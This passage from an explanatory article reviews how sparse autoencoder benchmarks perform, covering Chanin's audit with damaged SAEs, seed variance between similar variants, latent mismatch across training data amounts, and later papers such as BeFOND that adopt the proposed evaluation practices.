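Chanin also damaged a real Gemma Scope SAE to see which scores would change. When he shuffled its decoder directions, so that each latent was paired with the wrong one, both probing scores and the interpretability score stayed the same, because they use only the encoder. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to almost zero. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 did worse than the original on all six measures, but still scored about 0.74 on both kinds of probing and 0.69 on interpretability. From those three scores alone, a reader might mistake it for a mediocre trained SAE.

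### The most reliable measure and its limits

The 113-dataset probing measure did best overall in the audit. Chanin attributes this to its many datasets and the way it tunes each probe. Among the four SAEs with clearly different designs or sparsity, the measure's scores differed five to seven times as much between SAEs as they fluctuated during training. This ratio was about 14 for reconstruction error and at most 4.2 for SAEBench's original probing measure.

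Researchers more often need to choose between similar SAEs, so Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, each from three seeds. With one latent, the choice of variant accounted for 27% of the variation in the 113-dataset score. The rest came from training seeds and fluctuations during training. The variant's effect was larger than chance would produce, but too small to identify the best variant confidently. With 16 latents, a different variant scored highest for each seed.

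Of the 34 scores he examined, only seven clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction or how many latents were in use. Different measures also gave almost unrelated rankings of the variants. The variants may have been about equally good, in which case even a perfect measure wouldn't separate them. Even so, on most of these tests, the winner of a single run would depend mainly on the seed.

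### Similar scores from different latents

People who use SAEs to learn what a model represents also need to know whether another SAE would lead to the same conclusions. According to Chanin, a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds shared only about 30% of their latents. Other studies have found much higher or lower shares.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs of four designs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired latents one-to-one between dictionaries by their encoder and decoder directions. They distinguished strict matches, whose directions had to be close, from pairs that were only the best available.

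For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, but many benchmark scores hardly changed. Reconstruction was only modestly worse at 5 million tokens, and sparse probing was about as accurate as with 500 million. Interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. They also tended to rise when the researchers chose unusual activations for training, but this made reconstruction worse.

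Two SAEs can score equally well on benchmarks even if they have different latents. Suppose one SAE has separate latents for large dogs and small dogs, and another has latents for pet dogs and working dogs. All four latents are easy to label, a probe using two latents can detect dogs equally well with either SAE, and both SAEs may reconstruct the activations equally well. But no latent in one SAE matches a latent in the other, and none of the eight SAEBench measures directly compares the latents of two SAEs.

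More data can't always make SAEs learn the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. If several dictionaries minimize the loss equally well, the data don't favor any one of them. Ghosh and colleagues also cite evidence that the latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that groups of them cover the same few dimensions each time. An unstable latent may therefore be one of several possible descriptions of something real, but a claim about that particular latent needs to be checked against other training runs.

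### Which proposals researchers have adopted

The main proposals are to compare SAEs with null models, to tune rival methods as carefully as the SAEs, and to repeat training and testing with several seeds. So far, mostly people who study evaluation have adopted them. As null models, Makelov and colleagues used frozen decoders in 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used a random language model, and Chanin used damaged SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* reports results from five seeds and includes ordinary probes. Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemma Scope 2 still relied mainly on the older scores.

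In October 2026, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, including Chanin, introduced BeFOND in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. This design replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation in which overlapping latents compete to explain the activation. They followed more of the advice in testing it. They used *SynthSAEBench*, the 113 datasets and RAVEL, left out SCR and TPP, and trained each model with three to five seeds.

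With 524,000 latents, BeFOND's one-latent probing accuracy was 0.789, against 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE. The 0.015 gap is well above Chanin's threshold of 0.004 for this measure, and each average varied by only about 0.002 between training seeds. On RAVEL, BeFOND scored 0.827, fairly close to the 0.87 of SAEBench's supervised method. The best conventional SAE trained on the same amount of data scored 0.748. But the main comparisons are with other ways of learning a dictionary, not with ordinary probes or partly frozen SAEs. They show progress among SAEs but don't test whether SAEs have caught up with simpler methods.

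In the same month, Ghosh and colleagues added statistical tests and direct comparisons of latents. They still reported SCR and TPP, although Chanin had advised against both five months earlier.
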